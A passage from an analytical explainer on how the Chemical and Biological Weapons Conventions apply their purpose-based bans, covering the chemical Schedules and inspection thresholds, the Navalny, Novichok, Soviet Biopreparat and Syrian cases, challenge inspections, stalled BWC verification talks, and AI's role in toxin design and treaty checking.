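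That reading is hard to defend. A justification has to apply to the researcher's own holding, and it isn't enough that someone else could have a good reason to own the same vials. The literal reading would also defeat the treaty's purpose, because a small culture of a living agent can grow into a large stock. For the same reason, quantity is generally a weaker guide in biology than in chemistry. The CWC avoids the problem altogether by setting two separate conditions.

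The CWC's reliance on intention also has a drawback, because people in a large organisation may have different intentions, or none that anyone wrote down. The BWC's term, "justification", lets an assessor examine the holding without deciding what was in anyone's mind. In practice the difference is modest, because CWC inspectors also have to work from outward evidence.

### Who has to justify a holding?

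Neither treaty has a general rule on the burden of proof. A state that accuses another of breaking a treaty is ordinarily expected to support the charge with evidence, although both treaties start with a ban and then make exceptions, which might suggest that the holder must show that an exception applies. Criminal courts have their own rules for individuals.

Article VI of the CWC obliges each member to ensure that people on its territory make, hold and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, so a government cannot just plead ignorance of what a private company was doing. Under Article IX, a member that another member asks for clarification has ten days to provide enough information to answer the concern. In a challenge inspection, the inspected state must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. These rules require a suspected government to explain itself, but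 none of them makes an unconvincing explanation proof of a violation.

That procedure is now under way for Sudan. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said on 23 November 2026 that some members had asked for explanations under Article IX, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. She also offered technical help with an investigation and asked members with relevant information to share it. The BWC sets no comparable deadline for consultations between its members.

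Even a full explanation may not settle the dispute. *Chemical Warfare Agents*, a page from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), notes that governments cannot always agree on whether a programme is defensive or offensive. The governments judging the explanation also have allies and enemies, and the criterion does not protect against a government that applies it in bad faith.

### Would fixed limits help?

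The CWC's general definition of a chemical weapon contains no numerical limits. A legal ceiling on each substance would take some of the judgement out of these disputes, because companies would know in advance what they could hold and inspectors could report a breach without speculating about motives. The treaty's drafters did use numbers where they suited the subject. In the OPCW's published text, Article II's definition of a chemical weapons production facility excludes plants able to make less than a tonne a year of the chemicals concerned. It also excludes certain declared plants where such a chemical is an unavoidable by-product and makes up no more than 3 per cent of the output. Other figures determine what governments must declare.

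No single ceiling seems workable for chlorine. A ceiling high enough for a city's waterworks would let a small group hold enough for many attacks, and one low enough to stop the group would close the waterworks. If each kind of user had a separate ceiling, someone would still have to judge purpose by deciding whether a user was really treating water. A ceiling could also entitle holders to any amount below it. If the treaty had let every holder keep one tonne without question, the cylinder at Kafr Zeita would have been well under the limit, and holding it would have been allowed until the day of the attack.

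Another difficulty is that a limit on quantity would do little against a government that plans to obtain chemical weapons only when it needs them. States that wanted chemical weapons had historically wanted them for retaliation, so they kept a durable stockpile ready. Pearson argues that Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq wanted to use them at a time of its own choosing, so it could rely on more easily obtained chemicals when it needed them, and that having no stockpile would be an advantage if inspectors arrived at short notice.

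The definition is stronger without fixed limits, because nobody may lawfully hold any amount of poison for a hostile purpose. But the lack of limits makes inspectors' work harder, because even after measuring the chlorine in a warehouse to the kilogram, they still have to persuade other governments that it is too much.

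## Why are there lists of chemicals if the ban covers all of them?

The general purpose criterion covers far more chemicals than inspectors could monitor, so the CWC's drafters kept the ban separate from the routine checks. The Schedules, three lists in an annex to the treaty, determine most of what governments must report and where inspectors regularly go. A factory can make listed chemicals without breaking the treaty.

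### The three Schedules

The negotiators sorted chemicals by the danger they posed to the treaty and by how much industry needed them. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have been weapons, or could easily become weapons, and that have little or no peaceful use. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists mustard gas and the lewisites there, along with two toxins, saxitoxin and ricin. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry makes only in modest amounts, many of them precursors. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry makes on a large scale, and some of these are still very dangerous. Phosgene, which is used to make plastics, is on Schedule 3, though it probably killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas.

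The treaty's Verification Annex sets thresholds for each class, mostly in amounts per year:

| Class of chemical | A government must declare a site that | Inspectors may routinely visit |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | makes any, except laboratories making under 100 grams for research or medicine | every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | makes, processes or consumes more than 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | sites above ten times those amounts |
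| Schedule 3 | makes more than 30 tonnes | sites making more than 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | makes more than 200 tonnes in total, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | sites making more than 200 tonnes |

The last row covers factories that make carbon compounds of almost any kind, including those not on the lists. Many of the classic warfare agents contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, and a plant equipped to handle those elements would be easier to convert to weapons production, so the threshold for such plants is lower. The declarations give a site's location, main activities and approximate output, but don't have to name the chemicals.

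Even this rule does not cover chlorine, because it is not an organic chemical and is not on any Schedule. Waterworks and the factories that supply them do not have to declare their chlorine to the OPCW, even though attackers repeatedly used the gas in Syria.

Schedule 1 chemicals are subject to restrictions as well as paperwork. A member may hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. This list is shorter than the one for other toxic chemicals and leaves out law enforcement. A member may never hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for those purposes, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. It must do most of its production at a single small facility, and it may transfer the chemicals only to other members, normally after 30 days' notice.

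The one-tonne ceiling is a fixed limit, which would not work for chlorine but works here because hardly anyone has a peaceful need for these chemicals. The types-and-quantities test still applies below the ceiling, so a country is not entitled to a tonne. A defence laboratory with 900 kilograms of sarin would be within the limit, but its government would have great difficulty justifying that amount for research on gas masks.

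Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) says that the criterion already prohibits using any toxic agent as a weapon, and that placing a chemical on Schedule 1 adds a duty to declare and destroy it. This is slightly inaccurate, since members must declare and destroy every chemical weapon they own, listed or not. Listing matters most for stocks that a government considers lawful. A government must declare a defence laboratory that makes a Schedule 1 nerve agent for protective research, and inspectors will visit it. If the laboratory makes an unlisted agent of the same strength, other members may never hear of it and so would not know to ask what it is for.

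### Who checks the unlisted chemicals?

Julian Perry Robinson, a chemical weapons specialist at the University of Sussex, raised this problem in a memorandum to a British parliamentary committee in 2000. Pearson quotes his complaint that the OPCW's staff were "sighted only towards" the 29 chemicals and 14 families of chemicals then on the lists. Responsibility for the wider ban therefore fell mainly to each country's National Authority. Perry Robinson thought the criterion "absolutely vital to the future of the treaty", and Pearson added in 2006 that few people had considered how to apply it.

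Inspectors also visit plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, but the Verification Annex gives those visits the particular aim of confirming that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. Inspectors compare the plant's activities with its declaration and look for listed chemicals. They do not have a general mandate to find out why the plant's customers want an unlisted one.

Pearson's account of Britain's National Authority suggests how slowly the national offices took up the work. The Authority's annual report for 1999 concluded that such offices needed to "consider this situation further". The criterion first had its own section in the 2003 report, where the Authority mentioned a meeting about the regulation of chemicals in Britain. The 2004 report also mentioned a seminar for industry and academics.

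Pearson proposed that governments use the chemical safety rules they already had. The European Union's inventory of chemicals on the market between 1971 and 1981 listed 100,195 substances, and an allied military task force had called for a risk assessment of some 5,000 chemicals, most of them made in large volumes. A National Authority could learn from such work which chemicals are dangerous and who makes them in bulk, which would help with the first step of the criterion. It would not help much with the second, because safety regulators assess whether a solvent will harm workers or rivers and seldom ask whether the buyer intends to harm people with it.

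In 2003 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, agreed that the number of unscheduled chemicals capable of serious harm had "expanded significantly" with advances in science. But it called the distinction between scheduled and unscheduled chemicals "a regulatory matter". It argued that the lists would omit some dangerous chemicals wherever governments drew the line, and that governments had to accept some risk to keep verification "acceptable, feasible, and affordable". The OPCW members' first review conference that spring confirmed that the ban applied to any toxic chemical, subject to the treaty's conditions on purpose, types and quantities.

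The Board was surely right about the inspectors. Even the present system strains the OPCW's budget. In *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, from March 2026, Britain's representative, Rampling, was still arguing for a return to 241 industry inspections. But the Board's argument does not really answer Perry Robinson's complaint. The Board treated international checks as a complement to national laws and controls, so the risk is tolerable only if the national offices do their part, and Perry Robinson worried that they had barely started.

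Challenge inspections could in principle fill the gap, because they can take place at any site and are not limited to listed chemicals. But no member has ever requested one, according to *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, an explainer from the Russian news outlet Meduza.

### The poisoning of Alexei Navalny

Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, died in an Arctic prison on 16 February 2024. The authorities attributed his death to natural causes. On 14 February 2026, the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (2026) announced that samples from him contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison frogs. It called poisoning "highly likely" to have caused his death, given the toxin's strength and his reported symptoms, and argued that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity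 because he was in its custody.

Epibatidine is on none of the Schedules, as Meduza's *Why did Russia kill Navalny with a lethal frog toxin* (2026) confirms. According to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), chemists began making it in laboratories in the 1990s to look for new painkillers, but gave up because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one. The OPCW describes it as more toxic than VX, which is on Schedule 1, so the lists do not rank poisons by strength.

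Epibatidine can kill, so it is a toxic chemical. A pharmacologist's sample is exempt because research is a permitted purpose, but the same amount is not exempt if someone intends to kill a prisoner with it. If the five governments are right about what happened, the poison was a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, even though it is not listed in the Schedules.

The governments accused Russia of violating both the CWC and the BWC but wrote only to the OPCW. *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by Barry de Vries, a researcher in international law at Giessen, explains why. Both treaties cover toxins, but under the BWC an accuser can only seek voluntary consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Under the CWC, the governments could turn to the OPCW, which has investigators. They later questioned Russia under Article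 IX of the CWC, which covers requests for clarification.

Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026) reports that Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, argued that the BWC alone governed poisons of this kind and that the OPCW could not discuss them. This argument is poor because the CWC's definition covers toxic chemicals regardless of their origin, and Russia accepted a treaty whose Schedule 1 already contained two toxins. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, replied to the five governments on 2 March that it was irrelevant whether the poison came from an organism or a laboratory. He added that nothing prevented BWC members from taking up the case as well.

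Tarabrin relied on the division between the two treaties, though he could have argued that an unscheduled chemical was outside the OPCW's remit. After nearly thirty years, the principle that the ban is wider than the Schedules seems secure, even among governments with strong reasons to dispute it.

His factual objections are stronger. The accusers had not explained who took the samples or how they reached Western laboratories, and had not shared the results. TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results* reports his suggestion that someone might have added synthetic epibatidine to the samples during their two years in the West. Tarabrin also told the OPCW's Executive Council that companies in several Western countries sell the toxin, and that Navalny, as a prisoner, no longer mattered in politics. He offered no evidence of tampering, and five governments would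 have had to take part in the deception or be fooled by it. But the missing records are a weakness, much as they were with the soil from al-Shifa, because outsiders cannot check a result from a sample they have never seen. Tarabrin called the Article IX request a provocation and promised an answer within the treaty's deadline.

In July, without waiting for an international finding, Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories that it linked to this poisoning and to the 2018 Novichok attack in England, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports. The European Union had already taken a similar step, according to Hiru News' *UK sanctions Russians it says developed chemical weapons* (2026).

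De Vries notes that most toxins are absent from the lists and so largely escape routine declaration and inspection. But putting epibatidine on Schedule 1 would probably have changed little in this case. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research does not have to declare itself, and a murder takes far less than that. A secret weapons laboratory would not report its work anyway. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that the poison probably came from an ordinary chemical laboratory, whose staff could easily remove the traces before inspectors arrived. The Schedules and their tonnage limits are suited to finding a programme that could supply an army, and a single poisoning is too small for them.

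### AI and unlisted poisons

Lists also lag behind chemistry. After the Novichok attack of March 2018, four new entries on Schedule 1 did not take effect until June 2020. When Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok agent that August, the OPCW found that the agent was related to the newly listed ones but was not on the list.

AI can propose new molecules much faster than diplomats can list them. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for medicines, published an experiment on how people might misuse such software. They had it search for harmful molecules, and within hours it suggested tens of thousands. Some were known warfare agents, and many appeared to be new. The researchers made none of them. The toxicities were predictions, and a molecule predicted to be deadly may be unstable or impractical to produce.

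Millions of toxic chemicals were already missing from the Schedules, so a few thousand more would not matter much in themselves. The greater concern is that AI could help people identify the few that would work as weapons and then make them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group that the OPCW set up in December 2024, finds that AI is already speeding up the search for ways to make a chemical and the prediction of its toxicity. It warns that the same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify a poison. The report was public when the Executive Council met in March, but the Scientific Advisory Board had not yet formally adopted it.

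The group also looked at automated laboratories, where machines run experiments that users can order remotely. These are still found mainly in advanced research, but commercial versions are spreading. The group thought they might "alter traditional indicators" of weapons work, because a project would rely less on experienced chemists. This matters for the general purpose criterion because investigators infer purpose from such signs, and a small team would leave fewer of them if it could send its designs to a general-purpose laboratory that also serves drug companies. The law would still cover the resulting poison, but inspectors would find it harder to show what it was intended for.

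To counter this, the group recommended that the OPCW monitor automated laboratories, build its own expertise and engage with developers. It also wanted indicators of AI misuse that the organisation could share with its members. It did not expect any single assessment to stay adequate for long.

Inspectors can use AI too. The working group suggested using it to extract data from declarations and flag inconsistencies, with people checking the results. The group also saw uses for AI in analysing satellite images before a mission and identifying chemicals from laboratory measurements. Better processing of declarations would mainly improve checks on chemicals that governments already report. Better chemical identification could do more to narrow the gap, because a laboratory has to recognise an unfamiliar poison before anyone can ask about its purpose. But it would usually help only after an attack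 or once inspectors had a sample.

### Is a design model a weapon?

The general purpose criterion is hard to apply to an AI model that designs poisons because the model is not itself a chemical. The CWC's definition begins with toxic chemicals and their precursors, and a precursor has to be a chemical reactant. The model is neither, so it falls outside the definition's first step, and the question of whether its owner has a permitted purpose never arises. There are also no types or quantities of chemicals to assess.

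The hardware clauses don't help much. They cover munitions and devices that cause harm by releasing a toxic chemical, and equipment specifically designed for use "directly in connection with the employment" of such munitions. National laws that copy this wording, such as Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* act, have the same limit. Software that aimed gas shells might qualify as equipment. A model that designs chemicals almost certainly would not, even if its developers had built it only to find nerve agents, because it is used long before anyone fires a shell. The treaty's rules on production facilities depend on equipment through which chemicals flow, so they could apply to an automated laboratory that made a poison but not to the program that designed it.

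The treaty restricts what people do with an AI model. Article I forbids members to "develop" chemical weapons, and a government that used AI to design a poison for its army would be developing one, arguably before its chemists had made any of it. Article I also forbids helping anyone "in any way" to do what the treaty prohibits, so a state that knowingly supplied a model to another country's chemical weapons programme would be in breach. These rules depend on evidence of a weapons project, whereas the general purpose criterion requires a permitted purpose for any toxic chemical that exists. A company that sells a model for designing medicines needs no such justification, even if the same model could design poisons.

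The BWC leads to much the same result. It too prohibits developing the weapons and helping others acquire them, and its equipment clause covers only things designed to use biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes. Its review conferences have agreed that Article I applies to all relevant scientific and technological developments, so a germ designed with AI would be subject to the ban like any other. That statement is much harder to read as making the software itself a weapon, because Article I covers only agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery. A defence ministry could therefore keep a model trained specifically to predict which germs or chemicals would do the most harm, and other members would have grounds for a complaint only if they learned what the ministry was doing with it.

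## Does the ban reach secret weapons programmes?

Both treaties legally cover secret programmes. Anthrax in a classified military laboratory falls under the BWC for the same reason as anthrax in a university, and it needs the same kind of justification. Whether anyone will discover a secret programme is much less certain. Treaty inspectors did not uncover the Soviet biological programme, the Novichok nerve agents or Syria's chemical arsenal unaided. Outsiders learned about them from an accident, defectors, an attack or a new government.

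### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and ratified it in 1975, while it was building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that the government set up in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. Estimates of the whole programme's workforce in the 1980s run to about 60,000 people at dozens of sites, though they rest largely on the recollections of former staff. The programme's scientists prepared anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases for use in war.

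The programme was plainly illegal. All of these agents cause disease, and filling weapons with them is not a prophylactic, protective or peaceful purpose. Biopreparat did make some real vaccines, but that justified only the cultures those vaccines needed. Soviet planners also relied heavily on plants that could start mass production when war approached. Article I does not mention production plants, so an idle one with no germs in it would have been hard to fit under the text. But developing the agents and munitions that went with it was a breach whether or not the plant ever ran.

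The first public clue to the secret Soviet programme was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed meat from infected animals. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and some Western scientists found this explanation plausible. Soviet officials repeated it when the United States raised the outbreak in March 1980, and the BWC gave the Americans no right to inspect.

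Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier thought the meat story plausible, took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993 and worked out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line. Bad meat would not have produced this pattern. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples and notes that pointed to inhaled spores.

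Even the anthrax release did not quite prove a violation, because a laboratory that tests vaccines may lawfully hold anthrax, and some estimates of the amount released are small enough for such a laboratory. Defectors supplied the evidence of purpose. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev's government in private, and in January 1991 their specialists visited four sites. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors saw equipment that vaccine research could not explain. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

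Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, ordered an end to the work in April 1992 and told a newspaper the next month that military research had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. In a declaration to other BWC members that year, Russia said its offensive programme had run from 1946 to March 1992, so by its own account it had been in breach of the treaty for 17 years. Russia agreed to further visits, but they petered out in the mid-1990s without foreign experts entering the main military laboratories. Later Russian governments backed away from Yeltsin's admission. Outsiders know the programme existed but cannot be sure that all of it stopped.

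### Novichok

Soviet chemists began developing the Novichok family of nerve agents in the 1970s. They worked in as much secrecy as the biologists but broke no treaty, because the Geneva Protocol banned only the use of chemical weapons. Once the CWC came into force for Russia in December 1997, any Novichok agent that Russia kept as a weapon was illegal, although none was then listed in the Schedules.

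Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the Moscow institute behind the agents, had already revealed the work in the Russian press in 1991 and 1992. He objected that his government was creating new nerve agents while negotiating a treaty to abolish them. The authorities jailed him briefly and put him on trial for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994. His warning had little effect on the treaty's lists. As late as 2013, the OPCW's scientific advisers said they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

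In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, smeared a Novichok agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Skripal, his daughter and a police officer were poisoned but survived. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died in July 2018 after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the poison. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Russia denies involvement, but a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the operation.

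Under the general purpose criterion, the Novichok agent in the perfume bottle was already a chemical weapon in 2018, although it was not yet on the treaty's schedules, because murder is not a permitted purpose. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add the Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, the first time they had changed the schedules, and Russia proposed some of the wording. Listing the agents brought them under the declaration rules but did not change the legal status of the Salisbury attack.

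The attack revealed a weapon, but not a programme to produce it. No inspector has established where the agent came from or how much of it remains. The year before, the OPCW had correctly certified the destruction of Russia's chemical weapons, but that certification covered only the weapons Russia had declared.

### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria joined the CWC in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. According to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, the government gave in to Russian and American pressure in order to avoid Western airstrikes. It declared its arsenal, and other countries helped remove and destroy the chemicals.

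The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counts 26 problems that its staff had raised with Syria's chemical weapons declaration since 2014, of which they had settled only seven. The remaining 19 involved potentially large amounts of warfare agents and munitions. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare everything it still held, including any "chlorine that is not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention". This phrase applies the general purpose criterion to a single country. Syria had to declare any chlorine it meant to use as a weapon, but not the chlorine in its waterworks. It did none of what the Council asked, and in 2021 the other member states suspended some of its treaty rights.

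Inspectors made real progress only after Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. The new government handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), and helped the OPCW to visit sites. The OPCW had information about more than 100 suspicious locations beyond the 26 that Assad's government had declared. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 of these and had identified a warfare agent in barrels buried underground. But 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

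That month the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and equipment, in the coastal and central regions. Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered* reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's envoy to the OPCW, said there were more than 70 munitions, as well as ingredients for sarin. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used in making nerve agents.

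In August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014, according to *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a United Nations Security Council meeting. The bombs fell under the treaty's category three, which ThePrint, an Indian news site, describes as unfilled munitions and other equipment for releasing chemical weapons. An empty bomb counts as a chemical weapon because of its design, so nobody had to show what Assad's officers planned to put in it. Whether the sarin ingredients count depends on their purpose, and the munitions and documents found in May are likely to be the best evidence of it.

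*How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026) argues that the find confirmed that Syria's 2013 declaration was a deliberate fraud. The OPCW was more cautious in its report and said that experts were still analysing the material. Fraud is still by far the most likely explanation, given how long the government had refused to answer questions. Russia's delegate complained in June that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly, but by September he was praising Syria's cooperation and criticising the OPCW for dragging out the case.

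The full extent of Syria's chemical weapons programme may never be known. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Katoub did not expect a completely accurate declaration, partly because of Israeli airstrikes. After Assad's fall, Israel bombed sites that it said held the remains of his chemical arsenal. The strikes may have destroyed weapons, but they probably destroyed evidence too.

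### What can a suspicious government do?

Under Article V, a BWC member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult that state directly or ask for a meeting of all the members. Cuba asked for a meeting in 1997, when it accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, but the members could not reach a firm conclusion. Russia asked for one in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and that meeting ended in disagreement.

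Under Article VI, a member can take its evidence to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Russia was the first country to do this, in October 2022, with the same accusations about Ukraine. Only China joined it in voting for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Most governments evidently found the evidence weak, so the vote barely tested the procedure. But even a stronger complaint against one of the five permanent members would face that country's veto. The three governments that oversaw the treaty's creation (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union) all had a veto. Arms Control Today (2024) lists the Russian charges among the events that led BWC members to return to the subject of verification.

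The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged attack with chemical or biological weapons. That power covers only alleged use, so it does not help a government that suspects a hidden laboratory.

The CWC gives its members considerably more recourse. A member can ask a suspected state for clarification, which is due within ten days, and can have the Executive Council press for a better answer if the first is unsatisfactory. It can also go straight to a challenge inspection. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of its 41 members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. A suspected state therefore cannot block an inspection with the support of a few allies, as it could in the Security Council.

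The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at the border. It must take the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108, so it may have five days between the notice and the inspection. Inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours, but under a system called managed access the country may cover sensitive equipment, shut down computers and restrict which rooms the team enters. If it withholds access, it has to try to address the suspicion in some other way. The drafters wanted a country to be able to show that a military base had no chemical weapons without revealing the base's other secrets.

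No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser has to name a place, which may reveal how its spies work, and an inspection that found nothing would seem to clear the suspect. Five days is plenty of time to move a few vials, though not to empty and clean a factory. Governments may also fear that a rival would retaliate with a request of its own. After Salisbury, Britain gave Russia little more than a day to explain itself, then invited OPCW experts to take samples on British soil, which did not require a challenge inspection. Russia replied that Britain should have used the treaty's clarification procedure, which has a ten-day limit. Russia had a point about procedure, but more time was unlikely to produce a different answer.

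The longer challenge inspection goes unused, the more dramatic the first request will seem, which makes governments even less willing to make one. The procedure may still deter some cheating, because a government that builds a weapons plant has to consider that inspectors could arrive within a week, but nobody can measure this effect.

### The failed protocol and the current talks

BWC members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have given their treaty some of the same tools. The chairman's 2001 draft would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and submit to investigations when another member suspected a breach. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the approach behind it. It argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets.

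The first objection has some merit. The hosts can regrow a small culture after the inspectors leave, and an offensive laboratory looks much like a defensive one. But the 1991 visits suggest that inspections can be useful even when the hosts lie, because Biopreparat's managers could not explain what the visitors saw. A defector had, however, helped the visitors by telling them where to go and what to look for.

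Members returned to the subject in 2022, when a review conference set up the working group that is now nearing its end. The group was supposed to finish in December 2025, but CBW Events reported that it had covered only part of the chairman's draft by the end of that session. Further sessions followed in February and August 2026. By late August, delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates progress, because all agreement is provisional until members accept the whole document, and the hardest passages remain unresolved. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes continuing disputes over exports between states that want easier access to technology and states that want to keep the right to refuse a sale.

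The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

Success would not bring inspectors either. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) reports consensus that next year's review conference should set up another group to discuss verification. Members disagree about what that group should consider. The United States wanted it to look only at Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many others wanted a wider scope, some because they hoped to include the treaty's promises of peaceful cooperation. The American version would cover most of what matters for finding secret programmes, but it would leave out the separate ban on helping others to obtain the weapons. In August delegates narrowed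 the gap with a compromise based on the wording of Article I. They had still not settled whether any new measures should be legally binding, and the CBW Events reports record American reservations on that point.

Some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether a different forum would work better, and CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol as the obvious candidate. It would at least avoid the quarrel over peaceful cooperation, but it bans only use. Work under it could improve investigations of attacks but would do nothing about a programme like Biopreparat, which the Soviet Union ran for decades without starting a biological war.

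### Could AI do the checking?

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the BWC, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised BWC members to spend less time analysing the proposal's details and more time exploiting the political opening. The Kremlin's spokesman endorsed the idea, and Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, noted that even Russia was enthusiastic.

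It seems to have had little effect in Geneva. The daily CBW Events reports on the August session cover the American delegation's positions on verification, funding and expert panels, but do not mention an AI system.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that an AI system cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to. It could help them to collect, compare and interpret information. For example, software might compare a vaccine plant's purchases with its output and flag that it buys far more than it needs, which would help in applying the types-and-quantities test. But BWC members have no binding duty to declare their plants, and many do not file the voluntary annual reports that review conferences have asked for, so the data would be incomplete, and some of it would come from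 the governments with most to hide. The software could help investigators decide where to look, but they would still need access to a plant to find out what it was for.

### Is a ban without inspectors hollow?

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Fluegel describes the BWC as essentially "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". The Soviet programme supports an even harsher view, that a ban nobody checks may reward a state that cheats by leaving it as the only one with the weapon. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty, when the United States had already given up its own weapons.

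Defenders of the biological weapons treaty reply that it forces violators to hide their work, which is expensive. The Novichok case complicates this argument, because Soviet chemists hid that work too when no treaty forbade it. But the Soviet government could disclose its chemical weapons when it suited, and in 1987 it invited foreign observers to inspect chemical munitions at a base on the Volga and announced the rough size of its stockpile. It could never do that with anthrax. It had to maintain a false civilian organisation and a false story that tainted meat had caused an anthrax outbreak, and it could not openly threaten anyone with weapons it denied having. These burdens did not stop the programme, but they may well have deterred governments with less money and less interest in biological warfare.

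The ban also made a defector's evidence more useful, because an accuser is in a much stronger position when the accused state has already promised not to do what is alleged. Pasechnik described a violation of a treaty in force, and Britain and the United States used his account to demand access to Soviet laboratories. Mirzayanov described a programme that was still lawful, and the main legal consequence was his own trial. The cases differ in other ways too, notably in that Pasechnik had reached a foreign government while Mirzayanov was in Moscow.

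A ban can also remain in force after the government that broke it has gone. Yeltsin and Syria's new leaders both inherited illegal programmes and had something to gain by disowning them. The OPCW insists that Syria's obligations remain valid whoever is in power, so the new authorities had a recognised way to admit what they found, have it destroyed and recover their rights. The Executive Council restored those rights in July 2026. Syria's UN ambassador says the country is preparing its first trial over the use of chemical weapons.

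Thirteen years passed between the Sverdlovsk outbreak and Yeltsin's admission, and nearly thirteen between Syria's false declaration and the discovery of the hidden bombs. In the meantime, Assad's forces used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The ban gave the survivors a legal claim but did not protect them. The CWC had inspectors from the start, so a lack of them does not explain the delay in Syria. They noticed early that the declaration was wrong and said so for a decade, but could not find the weapons until a government helped them look.

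## How much secret defensive research do the treaties allow?

Both treaties let governments prepare defences against the banned weapons, and neither requires all of this work to be public. The work often involves making or handling part of the threat, as in vaccine tests, so a defence laboratory may hold the same organisms as a weapons laboratory and run many of the same tests.

"Protective purposes" are the hardest of the permitted purposes to police. An inspector can confirm that a waterworks supplies a town or that a drug company has customers, but a defensive programme may produce only classified reports. Its government has a legitimate reason to keep them secret, because a study of how well a vaccine works also shows where it fails.

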